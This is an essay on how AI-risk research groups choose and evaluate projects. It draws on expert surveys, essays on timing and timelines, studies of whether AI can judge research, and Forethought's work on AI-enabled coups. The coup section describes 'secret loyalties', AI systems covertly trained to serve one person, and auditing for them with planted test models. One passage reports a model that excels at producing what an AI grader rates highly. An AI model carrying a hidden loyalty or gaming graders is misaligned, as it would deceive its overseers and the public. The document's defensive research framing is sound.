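*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about risks instead of research. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran it together as a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously several times and can change their answers after reading each other's ratings and reasons. Sharing reasons should clear up disagreements that come from misunderstanding the question, and anonymity makes experts less likely to defer to a famous colleague.

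The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The experts considered 24 risks, but each estimated the severity only of those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each one was by 2030. They did this first for "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks, and then for a world in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

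These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition to develop AI | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
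| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe under business as usual. With mitigations, only five were above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. All 24 remained at least 5%.

An existential-risk group has reason to be cautious with these percentages, because they include catastrophes far smaller than existential ones. A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or comparable harm to society, so Hurricane Katrina would qualify on financial damage alone. The experts also volunteered to answer questions about AI risk, and Saeri and colleagues note that such people may be more worried than others in the field.

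The order of the leading risks is not very meaningful, since only 0.05 points separate the first from the fifth. The order also changed when all the experts were asked to choose the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, and competition to develop AI dropped out of the top five. Relying too much on AI came 8th on this measure but only 20th for severity.

### From a list of risks to a list of questions

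Even with a perfect ranking of risks, a group could not decide what to research without knowing how far research would reduce each one. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how tractable each risk was or which measures would work, and they acknowledge that their ranking reflects only perceived danger. Suppose a $10 million research programme would reduce the chance of one catastrophe from 20% to 19.9%, and another with the same budget would reduce the chance of a second catastrophe from 8% to 7.5%. If the two catastrophes would be equally bad, research on the smaller risk would do five times as much good.

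The gap between the two scenarios is only a rough guide to tractability. It shows how much the experts expected mitigations to help. Their estimated chance of catastrophe fell by about 10 percentage points for competition to develop AI but only 7 for concentration of power. Saeri and colleagues point out that some mitigations may already be under way, and that a higher risk has further to fall. They also described the mitigations only briefly, so experts may have imagined different policies. And if governments already know what to do about a risk, more research may be less useful than persuading them to do it.

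The two surveys can still be useful together. The Delphi experts put concentration of power among the worst risks, and it was their second most common worry. The IAPS survey included an area on technical ways to prevent it, but too few people rated that area to rank it. Tests of how well AI can do AI research were left out of the ranking for the same reason. A group that looked only at the IAPS ranking would overlook both areas. If it also read the Delphi results, it would have a reason to investigate at least the work on preventing concentration of power.

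### How one group of lawyers chose its cause

The law professor John Bliss studied how people in the field set priorities in practice. For *Existential Advocacy* (*The Georgetown Journal of Legal Ethics*, 2024), Bliss observed 59 online meetings of the Legal Priorities Project, a group that works on law and existential risk, and interviewed 53 people at this and other organisations.

Lawyers who work for social change usually choose a cause because it matches their values or because a community asks for help. The lawyers in the study tried to start without a favourite cause. They discussed what was morally important and then looked for problems that were important, tractable and neglected. They chose a cause first and then worked back from it to a legal strategy. Bliss called this the "priorities methodology".

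The Legal Priorities Project first concentrated on engineered pandemics. Its members thought a pandemic could harm huge numbers of people, governments were paying too little attention, and lawsuits could help, for example against laboratories with unsafe practices. They considered AI just as clearly important and neglected but harder to influence through law. New legal and political opportunities later convinced them that AI had become more tractable, and the change in that one factor was enough for them to put AI first, as in the made-up example.

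The members reached such decisions through long discussions, including a three-day retreat that Bliss attended. They also compared each possible action with doing nothing. Before commenting on a United Nations declaration on future generations, for instance, they debated whether their comments would make a difference and what else they could do with the time. One participant told Bliss that someone who proved AI safety was not a big risk "would be celebrated".

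Bliss considered the method an innovation but thought it would cause tension if the lawyers tried to build a wider movement. Supporters of a campaign may not like to hear that its leaders would leave for another cause if the arguments changed.

The study shows that a group can use these criteria and change direction. Bliss had no comparison group and no way to measure how much either choice reduced existential risk, so the study doesn't show that the group chose better causes than it would have by other means. Bliss also joined the organisation's strategy discussions during the research, and acknowledged that this good relationship with the organisation probably influenced some of the interpretations.

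### Learning the landscape

Allan Dafoe, who led the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argued for knowing many problems well instead of betting on one. In 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he described the research agenda he was writing as a "research landscape". The finished agenda, *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, introduces researchers to the whole range of questions that could prove pivotal.

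In a later essay, *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) wanted the field to hold a broad portfolio, with links to computer science, social science and policymaking. The main danger might come from a single superintelligent system, from many AI systems interacting, or from ordinary AI changing the economy and the balance of military power. Each possibility makes different questions important, and Dafoe was very unsure which would matter most.

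He also doubted that researchers could solve the most important problems in advance. He thought any plan for international control of AI written many years ahead was "almost guaranteed to fail". H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped others see that the world would have to control them. But when governments tried to agree on controls in 1945 and 1946, the result depended on details Wells could not have known, such as Soviet espionage and the personalities of the negotiators. A range of adaptable experts whom the people in power trusted would have helped most. On this view, MIRI's draft treaty may be more useful for what its authors learned by writing it than for its text.

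Dafoe guessed that roughly 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from things other than the written answer, such as the researcher's expertise, reputation and contacts. If he is right, rankings exaggerate the differences between questions. Suppose a typical project is worth 100 units, 20 for its answer and 80 for everything else. A project whose answer is twice as valuable is worth 40 + 80 = 120 units, only 20% more. Dafoe made his guess when the field was new, and the share may be lower now that the field has more experienced people.

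Research groups still need priorities. Dafoe wrote that a broad portfolio makes choosing "harder and more important", because a group can no longer dismiss most subjects at once. He also thought that trying to produce good answers might still be the best way to gain the other benefits. His argument is stronger against devoting a whole field to the highest-scoring question than against using scores to rule out poor questions.

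### Letting personal fit decide

80,000 Hours and others add personal fit to the three factors, because the same question can be a much better choice for one researcher than for another. In the IAPS ranking, the top area scored 21.25 and the fifteenth scored 17, a ratio of 1.25. If those scores are taken at face value, someone who would be 30% more productive in the fifteenth area than in the top one should work in the fifteenth. The uncertainty in the scores strengthens the case for using fit to choose between areas near the top.

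Rankings can also push people into work that doesn't suit them. If a list becomes a measure of prestige, young researchers may choose the subject at the top, do mediocre work and leave after a few years.

How much weight researchers should give to personal fit depends on how much the questions differ in value. Scores from 1 to 5 cannot show very large differences, since the highest possible promise score is only 25 times the lowest. A researcher who is three times as good at one question as at another should still choose the other if it is 100 times as valuable, but not if it is only twice as valuable. People who think a few questions matter far more than the rest will therefore give fit less weight, though they also need to be confident that they can identify those questions.

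Ranking questions by researchers' fit has its own bias, because people tend to be good at what they have already done. If everyone chose this way, researchers would keep joining crowded fields instead of starting work in new ones. Technical work on preventing concentration of power may be a field neglected for this reason, since few respondents to the IAPS survey felt able to rate it. A group can allow for this bias by giving someone a few months to try an unfamiliar question before judging their fit for it.

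## Deciding which questions to answer now and which to leave for later

Scoring a question on importance, tractability and neglectedness doesn't show when people will need the answer. Timing could matter a great deal if AI systems will do much of the research themselves. In *Which questions can't we punt?*, Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and Vaintrob (2026) argued that AI strategy researchers should concentrate on the early part of the transition to advanced AI, even if this means postponing some questions that ultimately seem more important. To "punt" a question is to leave it for later researchers, human or AI, who will be better placed to answer it.

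### The case for waiting

There are more open questions about AI strategy than people to work on them. The essay predicts that AI will at some point enormously increase humanity's capacity for this work, and that more people will take an interest. It calls the time before this the early period, which it defines as ending a month or two after the capacity for strategy research reaches 100 times its present level. It gives a rough guess of five years for this, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years.

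At 100 times the present rate, researchers could repeat five years of today's work in 18 days. Answering a question now therefore saves later researchers very little effort. The answer is valuable mainly if people can use it before the extra capacity arrives, or if it helps that capacity arrive sooner or work better.

The argument assumes that AI progress is fairly continuous, so that small transformations tend to come before large ones. If a superintelligence appeared suddenly, people might have to make the largest decisions without first having years of good AI advice.

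Cotton-Barratt and colleagues ask for more work that starts from the decisions people will soon face. They contrast this with three other approaches: treating the strategy as settled and just carrying it out, following the arguments about what will eventually matter most, and following curiosity. They accept that each has its place. A group that picks a question because its subject is important and neglected still has to explain why the question can't wait.

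### Questions that are timely

The essay sorts timely questions into five clusters:

| Cluster | Example of a question | Why work on it now |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the early period | Which institutions will AI weaken, and which will still matter? | Other plans depend on the answer |
| Preparing for early challenges | Which checks and balances will stop working once AI has a large role in society? | People have to repair them before they fail |
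| Looking ahead | Which early decisions will be hard to reverse? | People need to know what position to aim for |
| Finding levers | Which kinds of work should AI take over first? | Speeding up some uses of AI could change the order |
| Clarifying foundations | What sort of thing is an AI system made up of other AI systems? | AI may learn to use existing concepts before it can devise better ones |

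For the third cluster, the authors would look ahead only to roughly the point at which the world economy has grown a hundredfold, because they doubt that anyone can reach trustworthy conclusions by working back from later than that. MIRI's research agenda also works back from an end state, but many of its questions would probably fall within this limit. For example, governments would need an Off Switch before anyone built a superintelligence.

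One reader was sceptical of the fifth cluster because foundational work is slow and hard to evaluate. The essay argues that better concepts would stay useful for longer than most research because they would also help people direct AI researchers later.

The essay suggests several ways to find timely questions. A researcher can imagine that things have gone badly wrong one year into an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, and ask what they would wish they had understood earlier. They can also list the decisions that people will make soon and could get wrong because they are confused.

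### Questions to postpone

For topics that mostly concern later stages, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would assume that a question can wait unless they find a reason to make an exception. In space governance, for example, they expect people to decide how to divide up the galaxies only after the early period, when much more advice will be available. They would still allow some work on basic concepts and some rough study of what might happen sooner.

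They divide other topics in a similar way. Lawyers can postpone designing a legal system for humans and superintelligent agents to share, but rules for weaker AI systems could be useful now. AI welfare researchers can postpone deciding exactly how companies should respond when an AI system reports on its own condition. They have more reason to ask when AI systems might deserve moral consideration and which decisions about them would be hard to undo. One reader thought the best reason to work on AI welfare now was to avoid locking in bad norms, and also wanted to get sensible ideas into the debate before the public took an interest.

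The authors recommend at least a cheap first attempt at many of the postponed questions, in case they are wrong about what can wait.

Their colleagues have not dropped these topics. In November 2026, Forethought's *Our research* page included a paper on whether the first country or company to expand into space could lock everyone else out. This might count as timely, since it concerns an early and possibly irreversible step. The page also included a proposal to send a superintelligent guard with every probe that leaves the solar system, which is harder to justify on the essay's view. In another Forethought paper, from 2025, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued that people cannot always delegate such challenges to future AI systems. The essay proposed its approach for only "a good chunk" of the field's effort.

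The deadline for a question also depends on how long people would take to act on the answer. One reader pointed out that strategy is almost pure thought, whereas other preparations, such as monitoring and defence against biological threats, have delays that AI may not be able to remove. Suppose that engineered pandemics will become a serious danger in seven years and a monitoring network takes four years to build. Governments then have three years to decide what to build. If AI advice arrives in five years, as the essay guesses, it will come before the danger but two years too late for that decision.

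### How much to discount a question that might wait

The philosopher Toby Ord, who has also written for Forethought, made the main reply in the comments. He thought the argument worked if people could be certain that later researchers would do more than 100 times as much work on a topic before anyone needed it. But he was far from certain of that, which considerably weakens the case for waiting.

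He gave the example of a topic with a 50% chance of receiving that much work later and a 50% chance of receiving almost none. AI progress might happen inside a company that doesn't study the topic, for instance, or people might need the answer earlier than expected. If extra work now would be worth 1 unit without the later work and 0.01 with it, its expected value is

(0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.01) = 0.505 units.

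The chance of later help roughly halves the topic's value, and a 90% chance cuts it to about a ninth. A factor of two is important, but the best project on one topic is often more than twice as good as the best on another. Ord therefore concluded that timing should be one factor in the choice and "isn't a filter" that removes topics.

He then asked how a whole field should divide its work, assuming *logarithmic returns*, where each doubling of the total work on a topic adds the same value. Let *x* be the work on a topic, and let *w* be the topic's importance multiplied by the chance that later work does not make this work redundant. If we ignore the small value of work that becomes redundant, the expected value is *w* × ln(*x*), and one more unit of work adds about *w*/*x*.

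If *w*/*x* were higher for one topic than another, the field could do better by moving some work to it. At the best division, *w*/*x* is therefore equal for every topic, so the work on each should be proportional to *w*. Suppose that three equally important topics share 16 researcher-years:

| Chance that later work makes the topic redundant | Weight (*w*) | Researcher-years (*x*) | Value of one more year (*w*/*x*) |
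|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The weights add up to 1.6, so each full unit of weight gets 16 / 1.6 = 10 researcher-years. Nearly a third of the work goes to the topic with an even chance of becoming redundant, much more than a small first attempt would need.

These proportions apply to everyone's combined work, so a single group shouldn't simply copy them. Suppose a group has 16 researcher-years to spend, and other people have already spent one on each topic. The combined total is 19, which is best divided into about 11.9, 5.9 and 1.2, so the group should add 10.9, 4.9 and 0.2. If others have already spent two researcher-years on the third topic, the group should add nothing to it.

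The result also depends on the assumption of logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt had proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for areas that contain many different problems, such as a research field. He later called it a good starting point when nobody can estimate the effects of the work directly, but not always the right model, especially where people understand the possible interventions well. Logarithmic returns also make the first work on a topic the most valuable. If progress on a new topic starts slowly, as on Convergence's S-curve, a single researcher-year might achieve nothing, and the field should either spend more on the third topic or skip it.

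### Planning for a world without AI help

Cotton-Barratt agreed with Ord's mathematics but had doubts about treating the chance of later help as a simple discount. Work on a question that could have waited is useful mainly if AI help doesn't come in time. The group should therefore ask how much the answer would achieve without that help.

How much an answer is worth depends on why AI help is missing. If one company automates its research in secret and moves too fast for outsiders to influence it, an answer from a think tank may be worth almost nothing. If AI systems turn out to be excellent engineers but poor strategists, governments may rely heavily on human advice, and the same answer could be worth more than usual.

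If an answer on the third topic in the example would be five times as valuable in a world without AI help, the topic's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and the best division of the 16 researcher-years becomes 8, 4 and 4. If the answer would be only a fifth as valuable in that world, the weight falls to 0.02, and the topic gets about a fifth of a researcher-year.

Cotton-Barratt expected worlds where AI help doesn't arrive in time to turn out significantly worse, but was unsure whether researchers would have more or less influence in them. Ord accepted that conditioning on such worlds was technically correct. He thought doing so was fairly easy for someone already working on a topic, who can write for readers without AI advisers, but harder for someone still choosing a topic.

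They disagreed more about how confident anyone could be that help would come in time. Cotton-Barratt thought it was often reasonable to be more than 90% confident. By analogy, people before the industrial revolution could have predicted that, by the time anyone reached the moon, humanity would be far better able to think about space strategy. Ord thought that few topics would justify more than 90%. He noted that outside groups might not have access to the best AI tools, and that they might need an answer early because it takes time to persuade other people of it. AI might also become very good at engineering well before it was good at philosophy.

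On Ord's model, going from 90% to 99% reduces a topic's weight by another factor of ten, from 0.1 to 0.01.

Both agreed that a group could try to make timely help more likely. In a 2025 paper on how to do this, published by Forethought, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommended collecting the right data, making it easier for people to adopt useful tools, and securing computing power to develop tools that improve human judgement or help groups cooperate.

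A reader asked whether Forethought should then do any strategy research itself, or put all its effort into preparing to hand the research over to AI. The reader suspected the two might overlap in practice, because good strategy research could serve as training data. Doing some of a job may also make it easier to automate, just as knowing how to do a job makes it easier to hire for.

Some of the value of human research might be lost if the work were handed over to AI. Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* imagines AI providing "scenario planning on tap". Someone with experience of scenario planning replied that the main benefit often comes from getting the relevant people into a room and making them think about the future. Dafoe similarly holds that the written answer is only a small part of the value of such research. A government that received a perfect plan from an AI system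 might still lack officials who understood it well enough to adapt it.

### Whether AI can judge research

Ord's worry about uneven abilities is the easiest to test. To take over strategy research, AI systems would have to not only write reports quickly but also choose good questions and recognise good answers, often without any way to check the result.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. A model first wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts. Ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, then scored the proposals from 1 to 5 on their own and revised their scores after discussing disagreements in pairs.

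For the final test, the team kept 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores favoured the proposal that researcher preferred an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The margin of error for each model was about 10 percentage points. Almost all the other models did no better than chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

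According to Baig and colleagues, more thinking helped the best model, Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort level and 60% at its highest. The models also made systematic mistakes. Some changed their probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. The models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its prompt, although they were instructed not to focus on that.

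Such biases matter because the case for waiting relies on the quantity of AI labour. If 101 judges each had a 60% chance of being right and made independent mistakes, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. But 101 copies of one model with the same bias would tend to make the same mistakes, so their vote might still be right only about 60% of the time. Producing a hundred times as many reports would then yield much less than a hundred times as much useful strategy research.

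The human scores should also be treated with caution. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement reached 68% when researchers were strongly confident in their judgements after discussion, and went higher only when the team also required a large gap between the scores. Because agreement was so low on ordinary proposals, a model could fail the test without being much worse than a typical researcher at spotting good work.

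A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The schedule supports this for the researchers, who had 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals (three for each of five prompts), or six minutes per proposal before the discussion. These were proposals for experiments, and strategy questions are usually harder to judge because no experiment can settle them.

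*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested whether AI could come up with research ideas. Six models read the literature up to 2025 in four research areas and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the study compared with the papers researchers published in those areas in 2026. The models proposed many of the same tasks and methods, but rarely the concrete approaches that the researchers pursued.

This measure could penalise a model for a good idea that nobody else had. But experts also compared proposals with the 2026 papers without knowing which were which, and the AI ideas that matched no human paper did worst. The largest gap was in how likely the experts thought the research was to succeed.

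The result fits poorly with the plan to do high-level research now and leave specific questions to AI, because today's models seem better at finding general directions than at working out the details. The plan could still work, because it relies on AI systems several years from now. But a group that wants to use AI for strategy today should probably ask it for a list of possible directions, then have people choose among them and design the projects.

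General ability doesn't guarantee good judgement either. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that OpenAI's new model GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but had trouble working out what the user wanted. It also described the model as very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one writer's assessment, but the second tendency would be a serious failing in strategy research, where it is much easier to recognise a convincing report than a correct one.

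A group could allow for all this by estimating the chance of redundancy separately for each topic. It might give a high chance to a question that needs a lot of calculation and has a checkable answer, such as how fast factories could produce robots. It should give a lower chance to a question such as what would make a world government legitimate, because AI help with it is less certain, even though both questions may come up equally late.

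### Which timeline to plan for

Groups also have to decide which arrival date for advanced AI to plan around. Some people argue for concentrating on very short timelines, because fewer people are prepared for them and the risk of AI systems taking over is higher. William MacAskill and Mia Taylor questioned this in *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, published by Forethought in January 2026. They considered three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. For each date, they considered *leverage*, the expected effect of someone's work if that timeline is correct. To compare timelines, a group should multiply the leverage of each by its probability.

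They split the effect of the work using the formula Forethought used to argue against maxipok, with an AI takeover as the catastrophe. People who focus on short timelines often consider only how much they could reduce the risk, and forget to multiply this by how good the future would be if they succeeded.

To estimate how good it would be, MacAskill and Taylor each multiplied their probabilities of avoiding several other failures, such as a tiny group seizing power, a catastrophic war or pandemic, and people locking in bad values. On a scale where the best achievable future is worth 1, they got:

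| Full automation of AI research by the end of | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

MacAskill and Taylor disagree about the values by a factor of three to five, but both rank 2035 first. A longer wait gives institutions more time to prepare and would probably mean slower progress once AI research is automated, which would make power less likely to end up in very few hands. But it also means more years exposed to dangers such as engineered pandemics. They also expect authoritarian governments, especially China's, to have more influence over the outcome if AI arrives later, which lowers their estimates for 2045.

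Suppose a researcher could reduce the risk of takeover by 2 percentage points if AI research is automated by 2027, but by only 1 point if it happens by 2035. With Taylor's figures, the work is worth 0.02 × 0.21 = 0.0042 in the first case and 0.01 × 0.27 = 0.0027 in the second. The work is worth more on the shorter timeline, but the researcher should still plan for 2035 if it is more than about 1.6 times as likely as 2027.

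MacAskill and Taylor think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once probably have enough of an advantage on short timelines. Funders are in a different position because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. With more time, they can train people, start organisations and perhaps pay for large numbers of AI researchers. The effective altruism community's resources have grown by roughly 10–25% a year, and eight more years at that rate would multiply them by two to six. MacAskill and Taylor therefore advise funders who want to prevent a takeover to plan for dates closer to 2035.

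For people who want to improve the future in other ways, it tentatively recommends longer timelines, such as 2045. Humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover on those timelines, so the improvements are more likely to matter. The case is weaker than for funders, because MacAskill and Taylor don't know whether researchers could achieve more or less on a long timeline. Researchers would understand the problems better, but might have lost their close links with the leading AI projects.

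Both stress how fragile the numbers are. They had initially expected the future to look best on long timelines, and wrote that they could easily have ranked short timelines first if they had made the estimates on a different day. They considered the way of dividing up the problem more useful than the results.

This advice still allows a group to leave a question for later if good AI help will come before the decision, whether that is in 2030 or 2044. But a long timeline makes slow projects more worthwhile, and someone has to start them early. MacAskill and Taylor's examples include student outreach, supporting early-career politicians, and building up the field of AI safety in China. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that the evidence is too thin to pin down when AI will transform the world, so a group cannot wait to find out which timeline it is on. If it put off training students until it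 was sure that AI would arrive in 2045, it might lose ten of the years that made the training worthwhile.

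## Turning a goal into projects, measuring progress and changing course

After choosing a question and a date to plan for, a group has to design a project. It won't be able to observe the project's effect on existential risk, so it has to decide at the start what other evidence to look for and which results would lead it to stop the project.

### Writing the plan down

A written plan should cover five things:

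1. The theory of change, with each step from the group's output to its goal on a separate line.
2. The people who must act differently at each step. "Policymakers" is too broad, because nobody can check whether policymakers in general have changed their behaviour.
3. The outputs and outcomes the group expects, with dates.
4. The assumptions behind each step.
5. The results that would make the group end or change the project.

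The last item is easy to leave out, but it has to come before the work starts, because people who have spent a year on a project can see almost any result as a reason to continue. If officials ignore a report, for example, the researchers may conclude that they should write a second one.

Forethought's research on AI-enabled coups is a good worked example because the organisation has moved from describing the danger to getting people to act on it. Forethought argues in its paper that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. The people most likely to try are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. One danger is a *secret loyalty*, where someone trains an AI system to serve them while it appears to serve everyone. An army that relied on such systems might carry out a coup that human soldiers would refuse to join.

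According to Forethought's *Donate* page, Stefan Torges is responsible for getting the findings used, which he does by finding and supporting specific people who can take them forward. He has been developing policy proposals and technical agendas for auditing AI systems for secret loyalties. He also wants information security to prioritize preventing tampering with AI systems, since security against theft alone would not prevent a secret loyalty.

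The table covers the audits, one branch of this work. The steps follow Forethought's published plans, but the tests and deadlines in the last two columns are invented.

| Step | Who has to act | Evidence of success | Stop or rethink if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the danger and possible safeguards | Forethought's researchers | A paper that survives expert criticism | Experts show that the route to a coup is unrealistic |
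| Develop audits for secret loyalties | Technical researchers elsewhere | Auditors find loyalties that another team planted in test models | Auditors do little better than chance after 12 months |
| Use the audits | Security and safety staff at AI companies | A company audits a model before releasing it | No company has agreed to a trial after 24 months |
| Make a coup less likely | Anyone who might plant a loyalty | None that outsiders could observe | – |

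The second row uses planted loyalties because an audit that finds nothing in a real model is ambiguous. The model may have no secret loyalty, or the audit may be poor.

The group's passing mark also has to limit false alarms, because auditors could catch most planted loyalties and still flag too many clean models for their alarms to be useful. Suppose they catch 15 of 20 models with planted loyalties but also flag 5 of 20 clean ones. If one real model in 100 has a secret loyalty, auditing 10,000 models at those rates would produce 75 correct alarms and 2,475 false ones. Only about 3% of the alarms would be correct, and companies would soon ignore them.

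Writing out the steps can also show where more effort would help most. Suppose a safeguard has an 80% chance of working if companies adopt it, but there is only a 10% chance that they will. The overall chance of success is 8%. More research that raised the chance of the safeguard working to 90% would increase the overall chance to 9%, whereas persuading companies, if it raised the chance of adoption to 20%, would double the overall chance to 16%. This is the argument for a job like Torges's.

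Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* lists "impact" separately from research in its plans. Forethought intended to support technical work on detecting secret loyalties and to help companies add safeguards against tampering. It also intended to hand over its work on military policy, which concerns weaknesses in the command of autonomous systems, to organisations better placed to do it. A group can therefore have good reason to hand over a project that is still worth doing.

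Forethought has also published the most likely reasons it might fail. It could choose the wrong questions, miss a crucial consideration, have good ideas that nobody acts on, fail to attract the best researchers, or be too slow if advanced AI arrives extremely soon. Each of these would mean that one of the plan's assumptions was wrong, and the list would be more useful with dates and warning signs. For instance, Forethought could decide now that if AI systems take over most of a company's AI research before the audits are ready, it will send companies a rough version immediately.

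Forethought's one firm deadline was for funding. In late 2025, it had enough money to run on its basic budget until mid-December 2026, and it was asking for $3.9 million to expand and keep going until June 2027. A funding deadline makes a group justify its work, but raising the money shows only that donors were convinced.

### Outputs, outcomes and effects on risk

Forethought published more than 20 papers in its first year, and people have viewed its research more than 100,000 times. These figures measure output and reach, but not whether anyone did anything differently as a result.

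The clearest outcome is at 80,000 Hours, which now ranks "extreme power concentration" second in a new ranking of the world's problems. It told Forethought that Forethought's research was one of the main influences on the ranking. Forethought also says its research led Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, to create a fund for AI safety companies.

Forethought's influence on AI companies is harder to assess. Forethought advises some of their staff and says that its research has fed into their plans. A changed plan would count as an outcome, whereas advice is only an output. But outsiders can't check the claim because Forethought doesn't name the companies or describe the changes, though the companies may have good reasons for secrecy.

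Two AI safety researchers have given some evidence of Forethought's influence. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who recommended a grant to Forethought, wrote that its work on coups seemed "somewhat influential" and that important people at Anthropic and DeepMind thought highly of it. He added that he had not read much of Forethought's work. Ethan Perez said that Forethought had raised several areas of research that he and his collaborators had not considered. These comments are better evidence than page views because they come from people who can act on the research, though both men wrote them in support of a funding request.

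None of this measures how much less likely a coup has become. A commenter on the same funding request objected that publications, podcast views and influence among similar researchers don't show that real-world risks have fallen. They also asked which independently verifiable outcomes would show that the research was working, and which findings would make Forethought decide that a major part of its agenda was wrong.

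A table like the one above could answer the first question, at least for every step but the last. The commenter's example suggests an answer to the second. In Forethought's model, whether there will be an intelligence explosion depends on whether a measure of the returns to research is above a certain threshold. The commenter pointed out that estimates of this measure for computer vision run from 0.8 to 2.4, which includes values on both sides of the threshold. Forethought could commit to revising any plan that relies on an explosion if better data put the figure below the threshold.

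Rethink Priorities, which works on animal welfare and global health as well as AI, separates outputs from outcomes more explicitly. In its account of 2025, it says it brings about change through other organisations, not by working directly with the people or animals it hopes to help, so it mainly reports what it produced and the immediate effects. For example, it built models of how social movements grow, which the Centre for Effective Altruism now uses to plan its work with local groups. Its global health team completed 12 commissioned projects, and the charity Family Empowerment Media said the team's advice had directly affected a decision.

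Rethink Priorities stops there because measuring its final impact can be complex. Suppose a report persuades a foundation to move $10 million from a programme that produces 5 units of benefit per million dollars to one that produces 6. The gain is only 10 units, because the money would have produced 50 of the 60 units anyway. If there was a 50% chance that the foundation would have moved the money without the report, the expected gain is 5 units. To calculate this, the researchers have to know how good both programmes are and what the foundation would otherwise have done. With existential risk, they don't know even roughly how good the programmes are.

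Counting changed decisions can also distort the research, because researchers who need to show influence have a reason to recommend changes even when a client's existing plan is right.

Rethink Priorities said it was developing a system to track the later effects of its work and planned to present the results in 2026. It also promised to discuss null results openly. Its main lesson from 2025 was that even rigorous research has little influence without outreach and the right partners, which is similar to Forethought's reason for employing Torges.

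### What would have happened anyway

Training programmes should be easier to evaluate than research on coups, because they have many participants and anyone can look up whether a former participant now works in AI safety. Yet Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to the field, audited 17 AI safety training programmes and found that none had published a comparison group. Her audit, *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), estimates that donors have put at least $70 million into these programmes. She used AI to search for the programmes' claims and then checked every figure against the original page.

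| What the programme has published | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures that it chose before the participants started | 0 |
| The full cost of each outcome | 1 |
| The response rate for its survey of outcomes | 2 |
| The limitations of its main result | 2 |

Without a comparison group, a programme can easily take credit for results that are due to its choice of participants. MATS, one of the more transparent programmes, pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. It reported that 30% of its former participants would have taken part unpaid. People that motivated might well have entered AI safety without the programme.

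Even if a programme helps someone get a job, it may not have added anyone to the field. Thomas-Walters pointed out that an equally good candidate might otherwise have filled the job. Evaluators would have to ask employers to find out, and none of the 17 programmes has published anything on this.

She recommended comparing participants with applicants who only just missed a place. Programmes already have everyone's application scores, and people close to the cut-off probably differ very little. In a more formal version, called a regression discontinuity design, evaluators check for a sudden jump in outcomes at the cut-off score.

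Suppose that 18 months later, 60 of 100 participants work in AI safety, compared with 45 of the 100 applicants who came closest to getting in. The programme's effect is then about 15 percentage points. If it costs $30,000 per participant, it spends $50,000 for each participant who ends up in the field but $200,000 for each extra person it brings in. The groups also have to be large. With 100 people in each, the 95% range for the effect is about 1 to 29 points, and with 15 in each the comparison would be almost useless. Some of the programmes take no more than 16 people at a time, so Thomas-Walters suggested combining data from several.

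Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that its main goal is to get talented people into the field faster, whether or not they would have joined eventually. In an earlier survey, 10% of former participants said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months. He was reluctant to select participants at random because mentors volunteer their time and want the best people, and because he thinks human-level AI may be only a few years away. Thomas-Walters answered that her design doesn't require random selection and wouldn't disrupt any courses. It could also measure speed by comparing how long people in each group take to find their first job.

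Someone who had worked with another programme, ML4Good, objected instead that comparing the fifteenth and sixteenth candidates shows nothing about the best three participants, whom its organisers expect to have more impact than the other twelve combined. Thomas-Walters thought the best people were also the most likely to succeed without help. Both could be right, in which case the comparison would help a funder decide whether to add places but not whether the programme should exist.

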